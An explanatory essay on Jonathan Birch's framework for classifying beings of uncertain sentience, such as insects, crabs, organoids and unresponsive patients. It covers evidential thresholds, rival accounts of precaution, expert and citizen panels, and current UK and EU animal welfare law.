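# Sentience Candidates and Investigation Priorities: Classifying Beings Whose Capacity to Suffer Is Uncertain

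## What the two categories are and why they were proposed

"Sentience candidate" and "investigation priority" are two categories of beings whose capacity to suffer is uncertain. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of biology at the London School of Economics, defined them so that governments, companies and scientists could decide how to treat these beings before anyone knows whether they feel anything.

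Insect farms already face that decision. Companies rear black soldier fly larvae as protein for people or farmed chickens and fishes. The larvae pass through six growth stages before metamorphosis, and farms generally kill them before adulthood. Nobody knows whether crowding, heat or slaughter feels like anything to them. The farm manager still has to choose a stocking density and a killing method, and a ministry has to decide whether to regulate either. Delay does not protect the larvae, because the farm keeps running in the meantime.

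### Sentience, intelligence and the detection of damage

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) defines sentience as the capacity for valenced experiences, meaning experiences that feel good or bad to the being that has them, such as pleasure and pain. To have an experience, a being must have a point of view, so that there is something it is like to be in that state. A child running after a ball has a point of view, but the ball does not.

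Other writers use the word more loosely. In 2022 a team grew about a million nerve cells in a dish, connected them to the video game Pong and reported that the cells showed sentience, by which they meant only that the cells adapted to electrical signals. Birch objects that the living cells of a brain-dead person would probably meet that definition too. In *Animal sentience* (2022), Heather Browning and Birch distinguish a broad sense of the word, which covers any subjective experience, from the narrow sense, which requires valence. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nervous systems produced a raw feeling with no content, something like static on a television screen. An animal with only that feeling would be sentient in the broad sense, but it would be sentient in the narrow sense only if the feeling were pleasant or unpleasant.

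Birch picks the narrow sense because valence matters most ethically. He imagines a drug that turns intense pain into equally intense pleasure, and another that leaves the pain just as bad but stops it from rousing a drowsy patient. Doctors would have a strong duty to prescribe the first drug unless it had terrible side effects. The second might have some minor use in managing pain.

Sentience is distinct from intelligence. Its definition doesn't require a being to reason, reflect on its experiences or think of itself as a self. The philosopher Herbert Feigl pointed out in the 1950s that machines were already proving theorems and playing games, which suggested that reasoning and feeling might not go together. Intelligent animals have more ways of displaying what they feel, so sentience may be easier to detect in them, but a less intelligent animal could feel just as much pain.

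Nociception, the detection of actual or potential tissue damage by specialised receptors, is distinct from pain. Fruit fly larvae and cockroaches have nerve pathways that respond to intense heat. Finding such pathways raises the probability of pain only a little, just as finding light receptors in an animal is only weak evidence that it consciously sees. Pain usually combines a sensory element, which locates the damage on the body, with an unpleasant feeling, which a good painkiller removes. Some people with sepsis describe a sense of impending doom that they cannot locate anywhere in the body. Another animal might have only feelings of this sort, in which case it would be sentient without feeling pain in the ordinary sense.

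### Why no test settles the matter

The human brain does a great deal of processing without any accompanying experience. A person lifting a cup, for example, keeps adjusting the strength of their grip without feeling the adjustments. An animal's behaviour might come entirely from processing of this kind, and the animal cannot report whether it feels anything.

One way to investigate whether an animal is sentient is to look for abilities that accompany conscious experience in people, such as working memory. Honeybees in a maze with many arms avoid the arms they have already searched, which shows that they hold information in working memory. This makes their sentience more probable but does not establish it, because there is some evidence that working memory in people can also hold cues they never consciously saw.

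A settled theory of how brains produce experience would help more, but none exists. Some researchers tie sentience to the prefrontal cortex, others to different parts of the cortex, and others to the midbrain, a much older structure. They also disagree about whether a differently built organ that does the same job would be enough. Adult insects have neither a cortex nor a vertebrate midbrain, but Andrew Barron and Colin Klein have argued that the insect brain's central complex does a job like the midbrain's, modelling the moving body in its surroundings and weighing the animal's needs. That comparison is a reason to think that flies feel only for someone who also accepts a midbrain theory, not for someone who ties sentience to the primate cortex. Experiments on flies alone won't settle which theory is right.

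### From a rule for animal law to two categories

Birch first responded to this uncertainty by proposing a rule for legislators. The precautionary principle, familiar from environmental and health policy, holds roughly that governments should not wait for certainty before acting against a serious threat. People had often invoked it to protect animals without saying how much evidence it required. Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, set out a version for animal protection law with an evidence rule, BAR, and an action rule, ACT.

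Under BAR, a single sound experiment could provide sufficient evidence of sentience for a whole order, a broad taxonomic group such as the decapods, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The experiment had to give a statistically significant result showing at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species of the order. Under ACT, animal protection law should then cover the order. To show a credible indicator, an animal had to do more than possess nociceptors. It had to combine information about injury with information about its other needs, as hermit crabs appear to do when they weigh an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon.

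*Refining the precautionary framework* (Birch, 2017), a reply to commentators, gives the reason for wanting a fixed rule. In 2005 an expert panel advising the European Union reported that the evidence clearly showed decapods could feel pain and distress. In 2009 representatives of British bioscience answered that extensive studies had found no such evidence. Birch thought the panel had overstated its case and that the reply was misleading, because nobody had carried out extensive studies. Without a standard agreed beforehand, each side could dismiss the other's reading of the evidence as partisan.

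Three of the commentators, Culum Brown, Jon Mallatt and Michael Woodruff, thought one indicator was too few. Birch kept BAR's one-indicator requirement but added a clause to ACT that was the forerunner of the investigation priority. If experts disputed whether an order met BAR, or if the order showed only one indicator, a government could commission urgent research instead of protecting the order immediately, provided it reviewed the case soon. If the research found nothing significant either way, the government should lean towards protection.

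The vocabulary changed when Birch took up cases outside animal law. *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (Birch, 2023) applied the term to brain organoids, small models of the brain grown from human stem cells. An organoid belongs to no taxonomic order, so BAR did not apply to it. The definitions in *The Edge of Sentience* therefore use the word "system", which may be an animal, an organoid, a patient who is unresponsive after a brain injury, or a computer. They also replace the fixed count of indicators with a judgement about the evidence as a whole.

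### The two definitions and the third class

A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence about it meets two conditions:

- It shows a realistic possibility of sentience, one that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the being.
- It is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

A realistic possibility of sentience does not have to be likely, but it must be supported by positive evidence and a credible theory. The science is so immature that if being unable to rule out sentience were enough, everything would qualify. Birch acknowledges that the word "irresponsible" involves a value judgement, so calling something a candidate is partly a scientific claim and partly a claim about which risks decent people may disregard.

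The condition about richness is easier to overlook, but the classification of many beings depends on it. If one striking experiment suggested that fly larvae can suffer, but nobody knew whether they mind crowding or which killing method is quickest for them, a regulator would have reason to worry but would not know what to require. Birch thinks the right response is to gather evidence urgently rather than guess at precautions that might do nothing.

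Investigation priorities are meant for gaps of this kind. A being belongs here if it falls short of candidature and meets two further conditions:

- More research could plausibly lead people to recognise it as a candidate.
- Human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

The condition about human activity ties the category to practical urgency. Oddly, it also means that a farmed snail would be an investigation priority while a related snail in a part of the sea that people never disturb would not, even if the two had identical nervous systems and were equally unstudied.

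Everything else falls into a third class, which Birch calls "neither". It includes plants, single-celled organisms, zygotes and the bodies of brain-dead patients. He includes the brain-dead because every theory with serious evidence behind it requires a working brain. Plants have had more defenders, who point to how flexibly plants grow. Birch replies that animal embryos develop just as flexibly before they have a nervous system, yet nobody treats that as a sign that an embryo feels. He allows that plant researchers could change minds with results comparable to those from octopuses, which nurse an injury and come to prefer a chamber where they received a local anaesthetic. The label "neither" reflects the present case for sentience and can change, as the other two labels can.

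### What changes when the question changes

Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends that decision-makers ask which of the three classes a being belongs to instead of whether it is sentient. People can answer this question with the evidence they have, and can agree on the answer even if they disagree about what sentience requires. For example, a scientist who believes that only a cortex can produce feeling will say that an adult fly feels nothing. To accept the fly as a candidate, the same scientist only has to grant that the rival midbrain theories have serious evidence behind them, that the fly's brain may meet their conditions, and that a ministry should not rely entirely on the cortex view being right.

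In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, however, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) expect disputes over what counts as "evidence", "realistic", "irresponsible" and "rich enough", and they ask why Birch treats plant sentience as speculation and midbrain theories as credible. They also note that some investigation priorities might be just as sentient as the candidates, only less studied. They are right about this last point, because the categories sort beings by evidence, not by how much they feel. An animal can be in the lower category merely because nobody has paid for the experiments.

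### The duty behind the categories

Birch expects people of very different moral outlooks to agree that, at minimum, nobody should intentionally, recklessly or negligently cause gratuitous suffering to a sentient being. The labels create obligations only through this principle. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, such as torturing an animal for fun, or if the activity is defensible but the people running it fail to take proportionate precautions. Precautions are proportionate if they do enough about the risk, given the evidence, the stakes and the burdens of acting. A utilitarian can accept this duty because suffering is bad, and a follower of Kant can accept it because cruelty corrupts the person who inflicts it.

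The principle gains such wide agreement by requiring little. It does not forbid farming animals or experimenting on them. In a 2026 commentary, the legal scholar John Adenitire objected that seeking consensus risks settling on the lowest common denominator. He argued that animal rights would offer stronger protection, but conceded that governments are less likely to adopt them.

The concepts of negligence and recklessness extend the duty to beings whose sentience is in doubt. A cook is negligent if they boil a crab alive without looking into whether crabs might feel it, and reckless if they know of the realistic possibility but refuse to take proportionate steps, such as stunning the crab first. Being personally convinced that crabs feel nothing is no excuse in either case. If the crab does suffer, its suffering is gratuitous, even though the cook didn't mean to cause any. Even if crabs feel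 nothing, the cook still took a risk without giving it proper thought. So people whose decisions put any candidate at risk must at least consider what precautions would be proportionate. They may conclude that none would be, and Birch allows that this could happen with dust mites, even if evidence made them candidates.

The proposal reflects Birch's view that treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing (a false negative) is usually worse than treating a non-sentient being as if it could suffer (a false positive). Birch illustrates the false negative with Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after an illness. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and did not explain her feeding tube or the painful suctioning of her airway. She later used a keyboard to describe how frightened she had been. False positives waste money and attention on unneeded precautions, but Birch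 thinks this harm is usually easier to control.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that this holds in general. False positives can also restrict people's liberty, and with insects the numbers become enormous. They ask whether caution favours saving a neighbour or an ant colony of ten million from a runaway trolley. The objection is strong against anyone who would make large sacrifices on slight evidence, but weaker against a duty to consider precautions, which requires little and leaves the size of any sacrifice open.

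Several questions about the fly farm remain undecided. Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates and their larvae as investigation priorities, but calls the boundary a delicate judgement on which other experts could differ. Someone has to decide whether findings from adult flies apply to larvae, or findings from one species to another, and how to weigh brain features against behaviour. The farm, the ministry and the animal welfare groups all want different answers, so it also matters who has the standing to decide. If the larvae need more research, someone must also decide whether they come before snails or spiders, who pays, and what obligations the farm has to them until the results arrive. All of these decisions depend on how much evidence is needed to make sentience a realistic possibility.

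## Deciding how much evidence is enough

The evidential bar is the amount and kind of evidence needed for a being to count as a sentience candidate. Nobody could apply a bar that depended on knowing the correct theory of sentience. Birch doubts that research will settle sentience the way it settled the structure of DNA, which scientists argued about in the 1950s. A government can now ignore anyone who thinks the molecule is a single helix. His bar relies instead on a more limited agreement about which theories of sentience deserve attention.

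### Which theories count

Birch proposes that scientists who disagree about sentience can still accept five positions about the brain as realistic possibilities and agree on their order from least to most inclusive. He calls this agreement a meta-consensus, an idea from political theory. People who cannot agree on a policy may still agree on which policies are reasonable options, and on which of those are moderate and which are radical.

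| Position | What sentience requires | Animals that could be sentient |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mechanisms found only in primate brains, for example in the granular prefrontal cortex | Primates |
| R2 | Mechanisms found only in the mammalian neocortex | Mammals |
| R3 | The neocortex in mammals, or something that does a similar job in other animals | Mammals, and others with a suitable substitute, such as birds |
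| R4 | Mechanisms below the cortex, centred on the vertebrate midbrain | Vertebrates |
| R5 | The same midbrain mechanisms, or something that does a similar job | Vertebrates and some invertebrates, perhaps including insects |

The neocortex is the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, and the granular prefrontal cortex is a region at the front of the neocortex that expanded greatly in primates. Edmund Rolls ties experience to a sophisticated form of thought, so his view is close to R1. Global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, is most naturally a version of R3, since other animals might do this with simpler structures than a human cortex. Björn Merker and Jaak Panksepp treat the midbrain as central to experience but don't choose between R4 and R5. Barron and Klein compare the insect central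 complex to the midbrain, and their view belongs in R5.

Birch leaves out views more restrictive than R1, such as the view that sentience requires language. People who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often describe vividly afterwards what they experienced in the meantime. He also leaves out views more inclusive than R5, such as the view that sentience is located in the hindbrain, which contains the cerebellum. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normal cognition, even though the cerebellum normally has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex only 16 billion.

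In both cases there is evidence against the view. Birch excludes biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, because too little evidence supports it, though he cites no finding that refutes it. He allows that new evidence could widen or narrow the range.

Some materialists suspect that "sentience" covers several distinct brain processes, such as attention and self-modelling, and that different theories in the range describe different ones. Birch thinks they can still accept the range for now. They will eventually have to say which process matters morally, but until they do, lawmakers have no better word than "sentience".

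### Why neither "possible" nor "probable" will do

*The precautionary principle* (Jones, 2017) considers a rule that would oblige people to treat all members of a species as sentient if there were any uncertainty about whether they are. Jones wants far stronger protection for animals than most laws give them, but he rejects this rule because it would cover every living thing. He also rejects the opposite rule, which he thinks scientists have followed for much of their history, that animals should be treated as non-sentient until someone rigorously proves otherwise. He argues that pain probably evolved long ago and helps animals survive, so it would be strange if only a few kinds of animals felt it.

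Birch also worried that if people came to believe that their own immune systems kill billions of sentient bacteria every day, they might stop seeing any point in reforming commercial fishing.

Requiring sentience to be more likely than not would exclude too much. Suppose an official gives each of the five positions a 20% chance of being right. Three of them exclude invertebrates, so an octopus could be sentient only under R3 or R5, and its probability of sentience is at most 40%. The octopus would go unprotected until somebody settled which position is right, unless research on octopuses changed the official's mind about the positions. The equal weights are only an illustration, but an official who leaned towards the restrictive positions would give the octopus a lower figure.

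Birch gives birds as an example. Their brains are organised differently from those of mammals, so a supporter of R2 may conclude that they feel nothing. There would still be something obviously wrong with boiling a bird alive, and Birch thinks people can see this without first deciding that birds are probably sentient. In his view, a rule that required a high probability of sentience would permit recklessness.

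Birch gives no formula for anything between these extremes, because he thinks the criteria must differ from case to case. This makes his position less clear than his earlier rule. In 2017 Rachael Brown suggested that several weak lines of evidence should be enough if they pointed the same way. Birch disagreed, and asked how much better than very poor the evidence would have to be. His own rule at the time set a clear minimum of one statistically significant experiment, and he was willing to make it stricter. Some psychologists wanted to lower the usual significance threshold to p = 0.005, which would have disqualified Robert Elwood's experiments on pain in crabs, and Birch said that someone would then have to repeat them with larger samples. The 2024 bar can take in a wider range of evidence, but his objection to Brown now applies to it too, because it doesn't specify how strong that evidence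 must be.

### Evidence of absence and absence of evidence

A being can fall short of being a sentience candidate because good evidence shows that it lacks what sentience requires, or because hardly anyone has looked. Brain death is Birch's main example of evidence of absence. After the brain dies, the heart may keep beating for a time and the spinal cord may still work, but what remains could not support sentience under any of positions R1 to R5. Surgeons can therefore remove organs from registered donors. When someone challenges a decision to switch off life support, the serious dispute is over whether doctors diagnosed brain death correctly, and courts do not entertain the argument that living tissue might feel something on its own.

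Other beings are not sentience candidates because nobody has run the right experiments on them, so nobody can make a credible case for or against their sentience. A surgeon and a snail farmer may both be dealing with something that is not a sentience candidate, but this should reassure only the surgeon, since snails may fall short just because they have not been studied enough.

In 2017 Birch thought there were no clear standards for showing that an animal is not sentient. His five positions now provide one, since a being must fail if it has nothing that could count under any of them. A sponge clearly fails because it has no nervous system. An animal with even a small brain probably cannot fail in this way, because under R3 and R5 any structure that does a similar job to the cortex or the midbrain counts, and nobody has a full list of the structures that could do so. For most animals with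 brains, then, missing the bar shows only a lack of evidence.

### The problem of neglected species

A being can show strong signs of sentience and still not be a sentience candidate, because candidature also requires enough knowledge to design precautions. For example, two related species of farmed snail might show equally strong signs of sentience. Biologists have studied the first for decades and know which temperatures it avoids and how quickly different killing methods work, but nobody has studied the welfare of the second. Only the first is a candidate, so only its farmers are automatically negligent if they give no thought to precautions.

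Birch decided against loosening the definition of a sentience candidate for species with little evidence, because he would rather people gathered the missing evidence than guessed at precautions.

This does penalise neglected species, at least for a time. The farmers of the second snail escape a duty because nobody has done the research, and they have little reason to pay for research that would lead to that duty. This was less of a problem under Birch's 2017 rule, because evidence from two related orders could extend protection to a third, and there was a presumption in favour of protection when research was inconclusive. The 2024 definitions contain no such presumption. However, Birch proposes that companies farming investigation priorities should need a licence, which could require them to fund research, so the second snail's farmers would still have some obligations.

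Some precautions also require very little knowledge of the species. A government could refuse to allow new farms, or cap the number of animals, without knowing what temperature the snail prefers. Birch could reply that nobody can judge whether a ban is proportionate without some idea of the suffering it would prevent. That reply is fair for closing an existing industry, where people would lose their livelihoods, but less convincing for an industry that has not started, because waiting would do much less harm. The definition would be fairer to neglected species if the requirement for welfare knowledge applied to each precaution separately instead of to the being as a whole.

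### A numerical threshold

Some philosophers would replace Birch's phrase "irresponsible to ignore" with a number. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long propose that a being with at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious deserves some moral consideration. Sebo compares the risk to drunk driving, which is wrong even if a single trip has only a one in a thousand chance of killing someone. Anyone who accepts this needs a reason to ignore the same odds of harming an animal.

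A numerical threshold would make it easier to check that officials hold crabs and snails to the same standard. This one is also very inclusive because it applies to consciousness of any kind, while Birch requires a realistic possibility of good or bad feelings.

The probability is hard to estimate. Suppose a biologist gives a 1% chance to the theories that would allow a worm to feel anything, and a 10% chance that the worm's nervous system meets their conditions. Multiplying the two gives one in a thousand, which just meets a one-in-a-thousand threshold. If the biologist lowers the second guess to 5%, the worm falls below the threshold, even though the evidence about worms hasn't changed. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) argues similarly that the margins of error for machines are so wide that people often can't be confident which side of a threshold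 a system is on.

McClelland makes this objection to precautionary thresholds generally, including Birch's. Birch's wording does leave borderline cases, but a being that narrowly misses candidature can still be an investigation priority. A mistake about such a being therefore matters less than it would under a numerical threshold, where a near miss may mean no consideration at all.

### Weighting by probability

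Shriver (2020), in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, describes a method with no threshold. He imagines a fire at a university's agricultural research facility, where firefighters have time to save only one group of animals. He gives each kind of animal a made-up probability of sentience and multiplies it by the number of animals in the group.

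| Group | Number | Probability of sentience | Expected number of sentient animals saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Chickens | 15 | 80% | 12 |
| Fish | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Ants | 70 | 10% | 7 |

On these figures, the firefighters should save the fish. If all four kinds met a precautionary standard and then counted equally, the firefighters would save the ants, which have the weakest evidence of sentience. Shriver does not blame the precautionary approach for this, since it was not designed for such choices. Weighting accounts for both the numbers and the strength of the evidence, and it is popular among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. American producers slaughter about 7 billion broiler chickens and 34 million cows a year, so the comparison would hardly change if chickens were slightly less likely to be sentient.

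The guesses matter a lot in closer cases. If the ants' probability were 14% instead of 10%, they would come out ahead of the cows. Shriver also acknowledges that the method gives some weight to every theory that nobody has definitively ruled out, including theories that contradict each other, so some of the evidence in the calculation must be irrelevant. Another weakness he acknowledges is that people may be tempted to adjust their numbers whenever an expert expresses an opinion, without checking the reasoning.

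In 2017, Birch responded to a proposal of this kind from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Birch sympathised with the goal of maximising expected welfare and accepted that his own threshold rule could serve as a shortcut towards it. But a full calculation would need a common scale for a crab's suffering and a food producer's lost income, and he expected arguments about that scale to delay action endlessly. A government using a threshold can act without settling those arguments first.

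Shriver recommends a precautionary threshold for basic legal protections and weighting for choices between competing harms. Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, also defend a threshold, because people who want to avoid excessive risks of causing suffering need a way to tell when a risk is excessive. Using each method for its own purpose, as Shriver suggests, seems right. A ministry could use Birch's threshold to decide that crabs and chickens should both have legal protection, but it would still need rough probabilities to decide which to spend its welfare budget on first.

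### Assuming that all animals are conscious

Kristin Andrews, a philosopher at York University, proposes that researchers stop asking which animals are conscious. Researchers currently use markers, which are observable features that raise the probability of sentience. In *New paper in Mind & Language*, Andrews considers how to respond when these markers are applied to the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Researchers could accept that the worms are conscious, reject the particular markers, or, as she prefers, stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. According to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, she argues partly that no marker counts against consciousness while new positive ones keep appearing, so researchers could eventually find some for any animal.

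Andrews thinks that only a secure theory of consciousness could show which animals are conscious. She expects scientists to make better progress towards such a theory if they assume that all animals are conscious and study how their experiences differ. But in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, she allows that further study might show that some species are not conscious.

In 2017, Birch replied to a similar proposal by Simon Leadbeater, who wanted the law to presume that all animals are sentient. Birch pointed out that the European Union's Lisbon Treaty already describes animals in general as sentient, yet European law protects only some of them, and lawmakers choose which ones case by case. He argued that a universal presumption would be ineffective without a clear way to decide the exceptions. This is a good objection to a legal presumption, but it mostly does not apply to Andrews's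 proposal, which is about research. A scientist who wrongly assumes that worms are conscious may lose some time, whereas a ministry that makes the same mistake may place heavy burdens on other people.

Andrews's objection to markers is more troublesome for Birch, who relies on them for most of his judgements about animals. He considered the same problem in 2017, when he wrote that if several credible indicators turned up in single-celled organisms, people would have to drop those indicators or protect the organisms. He was not sure which he would choose. His 2024 book suggests another answer, though he did not write it as a reply to Andrews. A marker can now count for more or less depending on whether the animal's nervous system could support sentience under one of the five positions. The bar therefore depends less on any single marker and more on the range of theories.

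### Whether the bar is neutral between theories

In 2026 the journal *Animal Sentience* published a series of commentaries on Birch's book, several of which discuss that range or the attitude to risk behind the bar. The journal has not yet published a reply from Birch, but his earlier work contains material he could use in one.

Lakhany argues that Birch cannot guide action without taking a side on the nature of consciousness. Birch counts biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient, among the views that reasonable people may hold, but he excludes plants and single-celled organisms because they lack a kind of evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. If every reasonable view counted, all life would qualify and the category would not help anyone decide what to do. Counting only views with scientific evidence avoids this problem, but it requires Birch to take a side.

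Birch could reply that a view can be reasonable to hold without being a suitable basis for policy. He lists "biopsychism-as-hypothesis" as a reasonable position, and he expects biopsychists to admit that their view is speculative and accept the five positions for now. This works for a biopsychist who hopes that evidence will arrive later, but not for one who thinks that brains and behaviour are the wrong places to look. Lakhany is right that the bar is not neutral towards that person, and Birch should concede this. A ministry that has to regulate fly farms needs a bar that is neutral between cortex theories and midbrain theories, but that bar can still require evidence for any theory.

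The title of Daniel West's commentary, *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, suggests a more basic doubt, that scientists may not agree even on the range of positions. Birch presents the meta-consensus as a proposal. He argues that everyone should be able to accept the five positions given the evidence, but this doesn't show that everyone does. His best example of existing agreement is the legal treatment of brain death, which supports only the exclusion of bodies without a working brain and doesn't show that a cortex theorist takes R5 seriously.

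The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Andrews, Sebo and Birch launched in April 2024, is better evidence of agreement. According to York University, it affirms "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious awareness in reptiles, amphibians, fish, cephalopods, decapods and insects. The three philosophers favour different thresholds of evidence but could still agree on this wording. However, people can agree on a list of animals without agreeing on a range of theories, and the declaration concerns consciousness in general, not specifically good or bad feelings.

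If the agreement turned out not to exist, Birch could still defend the five positions as the range that the evidence supports, but the bar would be weaker politically. A ministry could tell a sceptical industry only that it found Birch's reading of the evidence convincing, not that scientists on all sides accept the range.

### Which risks to avoid, and how strongly

Żuradzki regards the framework as a major contribution but wants Birch to say more about risk. Among other things, he asks Birch to justify giving priority to avoiding false negatives, in a way that takes account of the type of case. Giving pain relief to an unresponsive patient has few downsides, while restricting research on fruit flies could delay medical discoveries, so a reason that justifies the first may not justify the second.

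Żuradzki also asks Birch to distinguish between forms of risk aversion that lead to different policies. For example, a charity might have enough money to improve slaughter on an insect farm or conditions on a chicken farm, but not both. Two cautious people could choose differently. Someone who most fears the worst outcome may choose the insects, because an enormous number of them would suffer if they are sentient. Someone who most fears achieving nothing may choose the chickens, whose sentience is much less doubtful.

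Birch leaves it to experts to judge which beings are sentience candidates, and an expert who worries more about false negatives will find a risk "irresponsible to ignore" on weaker evidence than one who worries more about waste. Birch could reply that he leaves such trade-offs to an informed and inclusive democratic discussion of each case, and that recommendations will naturally differ when the downsides differ. But that discussion covers the choice of precautions, not how much evidence is needed to count a being as a candidate.

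In *How precaution should track uncertainty in animal sentience judgements*, Carranza Pinedo (2026) discusses how the strength of precautions should relate to the degree of uncertainty. A bar seems too crude for this, since a being either clears it or doesn't. Birch could reply that clearing the bar obliges people only to discuss precautions. If the evidence is credible but thin, he wants advisers to say so, with phrases such as "low confidence" and "remote chance". In LSE's *Expert Voices* (2026), he describes his own reports as full of such language. He also wants whoever chooses the precautions to take this uncertainty into account. Weak evidence might then justify a cheap change to a slaughter method but not a ban on the industry.

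Birch offers no formula for matching precautions to evidence, and one could not be based on the probability of sentience alone. Suppose two animals each have a 20% probability of sentience, one based on fifty careful studies and the other on an expert's guess. More research on the first will probably not change the figure much, so a government can reasonably make lasting rules for that animal. A single experiment on the second might move the figure to 2% or 70%, so it makes more sense to take cheap, reversible precautions and pay for the experiment.

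## Deciding who judges the evidence

Two biologists can agree about every experiment on shrimps and still disagree about whether shrimps are sentience candidates. One thinks ignoring the evidence would be irresponsible, and the other thinks a decent person could wait for more. Birch calls such judgements "mixed" because they depend on values as well as science.

He still wants experts to make them. An expert panel would decide whether crabs, for example, are candidates. If they are, a panel of ordinary citizens would decide which precautions are proportionate, such as a requirement to stun crabs before slaughter.

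### The tyranny of expert values

Birch involves citizens because of a danger he calls the "tyranny of expert values". Expert advice often reflects the experts' own way of weighing harms, and governments act on the advice before anyone has debated those values. In March 2020, for example, scientific advisers urged the UK government to close schools as soon as practicable. Children were at very low risk from COVID-19 and the closures harmed them, but the advisers had implicitly judged that a shortage of intensive care beds would be worse. Birch objects to a small group of scientists making this trade-off for the whole country, though he doesn't claim they were wrong.

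Birch doesn't think adding ethicists would solve the problem. Ethicists can explain a conflict between values, but they have no special knowledge of how to resolve it. A formula would not help either. Some of his colleagues at LSE want to compare policies by the years of well-being they produce, but someone would still have to decide how much a year of a dog's well-being counts relative to a year of a person's. Politicians are accountable to voters, but elections are mostly about taxes and spending, and animals can't vote. Referendums are too cumbersome to repeat whenever new evidence appears.

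A citizens' panel would have at least 150 members who together resemble the wider population. They would hear from experts and then talk in groups of 10 to 25. They could bring in extra members to speak for anyone badly affected, including animals. Elected politicians could accept, change or reject the panel's recommendations.

Birch had doubts about such panels until he answered questions from several on genome editing in 2021 and 2022. He had feared "expertise laundering", in which experts hear their own opinions repeated back to them as the will of the people. But the members deferred to experts on the science and often disagreed with them about values. They saw, for instance, that editing animals to resist disease might help make intensive farming permanent.

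Experts can also influence a panel by choosing which options it considers. At Climate Assembly UK, 99% of members supported forests and better forest management, but nobody asked them to choose between planting 30 million trees a year and planting 100 million. Birch would publish the list of options in advance and let outside groups add any feasible ones the experts left out.

### Why experts still judge candidature

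Birch's argument about school closures seems to apply to candidature too. An expert who calls a risk "irresponsible to ignore" has weighed possible suffering against the burden of unnecessary precautions. Fischer and colleagues point out that the 2021 review of crabs and octopuses, which Birch led, used a standard of evidence that deliberately allows some false positives to avoid false negatives. That choice may be sensible, but the public had no part in it.

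Birch's defence is partly that the public lacks the necessary expertise. It would be pointless to ask 150 people whether an insect's central complex works like a vertebrate's midbrain. He also stresses that candidature only starts a discussion, so the experts' values do not determine the policy.

This second point holds only when the experts decide that an animal is a sentience candidate. A citizens' panel can then still conclude that no precaution is worth the burden. If the experts decide that crabs, for example, are not candidates, no citizens' panel meets, and the public never examines the values behind that decision. Birch limits the harm by recommending some protection for investigation priorities too, but experts also decide which animals go into that category.

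It would be better to split the mixed judgement into its two parts. Citizens could decide in advance how cautious to be by considering imaginary cases. They might be asked, for example, whether it would be irresponsible to ignore a risk if one good experiment suggested pain and two others found nothing. Experts would then apply the citizens' answers to real animals. Outside groups could also have the right to challenge a classification before a citizens' panel, as Birch would let them add to the list of precautions. Neither change would require members of the public to settle disputes between neuroscientists.

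### Who decides at present

No official body in the UK has the job of sorting animals into Birch's categories. Ministers decide which invertebrates to protect, under two laws with different tests.

The older law, the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, makes it an offence to cause unnecessary suffering to a protected animal. It covers only vertebrates, which according to its explanatory notes were then "the only demonstrably sentient animals". Ministers can add invertebrates if they are satisfied, on the basis of scientific evidence, that they can experience pain or suffering. Read literally, this is stricter than Birch's bar, because a minister could accept a realistic possibility that snails feel pain without being satisfied that they do.

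Under the UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, which already covers cephalopods and decapods, ministers can add any other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve. The Act sets no standard of evidence and does not require ministers to consult scientists. The official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, refer only to what the minister "considers" to be sentient. This law is easier to extend, but it does much less, because it concerns how the government makes policy and does not ban boiling crabs alive.

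Ministers can commission a scientific review before deciding, but they don't have to follow it. LSE's government-commissioned *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* recommended including both groups in the 2006 Act and in any future sentience law. The government added them to the bill that became the 2022 Act, but not to the 2006 Act. In March 2026, the Animal Sentience Committee, which the 2022 Act created, was still suggesting that the 2006 Act include them, in its response to the government's *Animal welfare strategy for England 2025*.

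The UK's Animal Sentience Committee says it focuses on animal welfare, "not on the definition or philosophical meaning of animal sentience", and it does not decide which animals are sentient. Ministers appoint its members, who include vets and an agricultural economist. The committee can report on whether the government has paid due regard to animal welfare in any central government policy, and ministers must reply to Parliament within three months. The government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee’s views on the Glue Traps* (2026) is one such reply. The committee cannot force ministers to change anything, and its recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage.

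The Animal Sentience Committee has nevertheless pressed for more protection for invertebrates. In *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (January 2026), it criticised the omission of decapods from the law on animal experiments, which lets researchers perform painful procedures on them without a licence or ethical review. The committee wanted four existing laws to use the 2022 definition of an animal. It also noted growing discussion of some insects and arachnids, and asked for a clear process for reviewing new evidence of sentience. However, it told MPs that this opinion was not a formal report, so the government did not have to respond. In *Animal Experiments* (2026), the Home Office's answer to a parliamentary question that same month, the minister Dan Jarvis said the government remained committed to an "evidence-based and proportionate approach"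 to decapod welfare.

The European Food Safety Authority gives scientific advice to the European Union but cannot make law. Its experts concluded in 2005 that decapods could feel pain, but when EU lawmakers revised the rules on animal experiments in 2010, they protected cephalopods and left decapods out. Since 2021 the authority has also assessed yellow mealworms and other farmed insects, but those assessments concern whether the insects are safe for people to eat.

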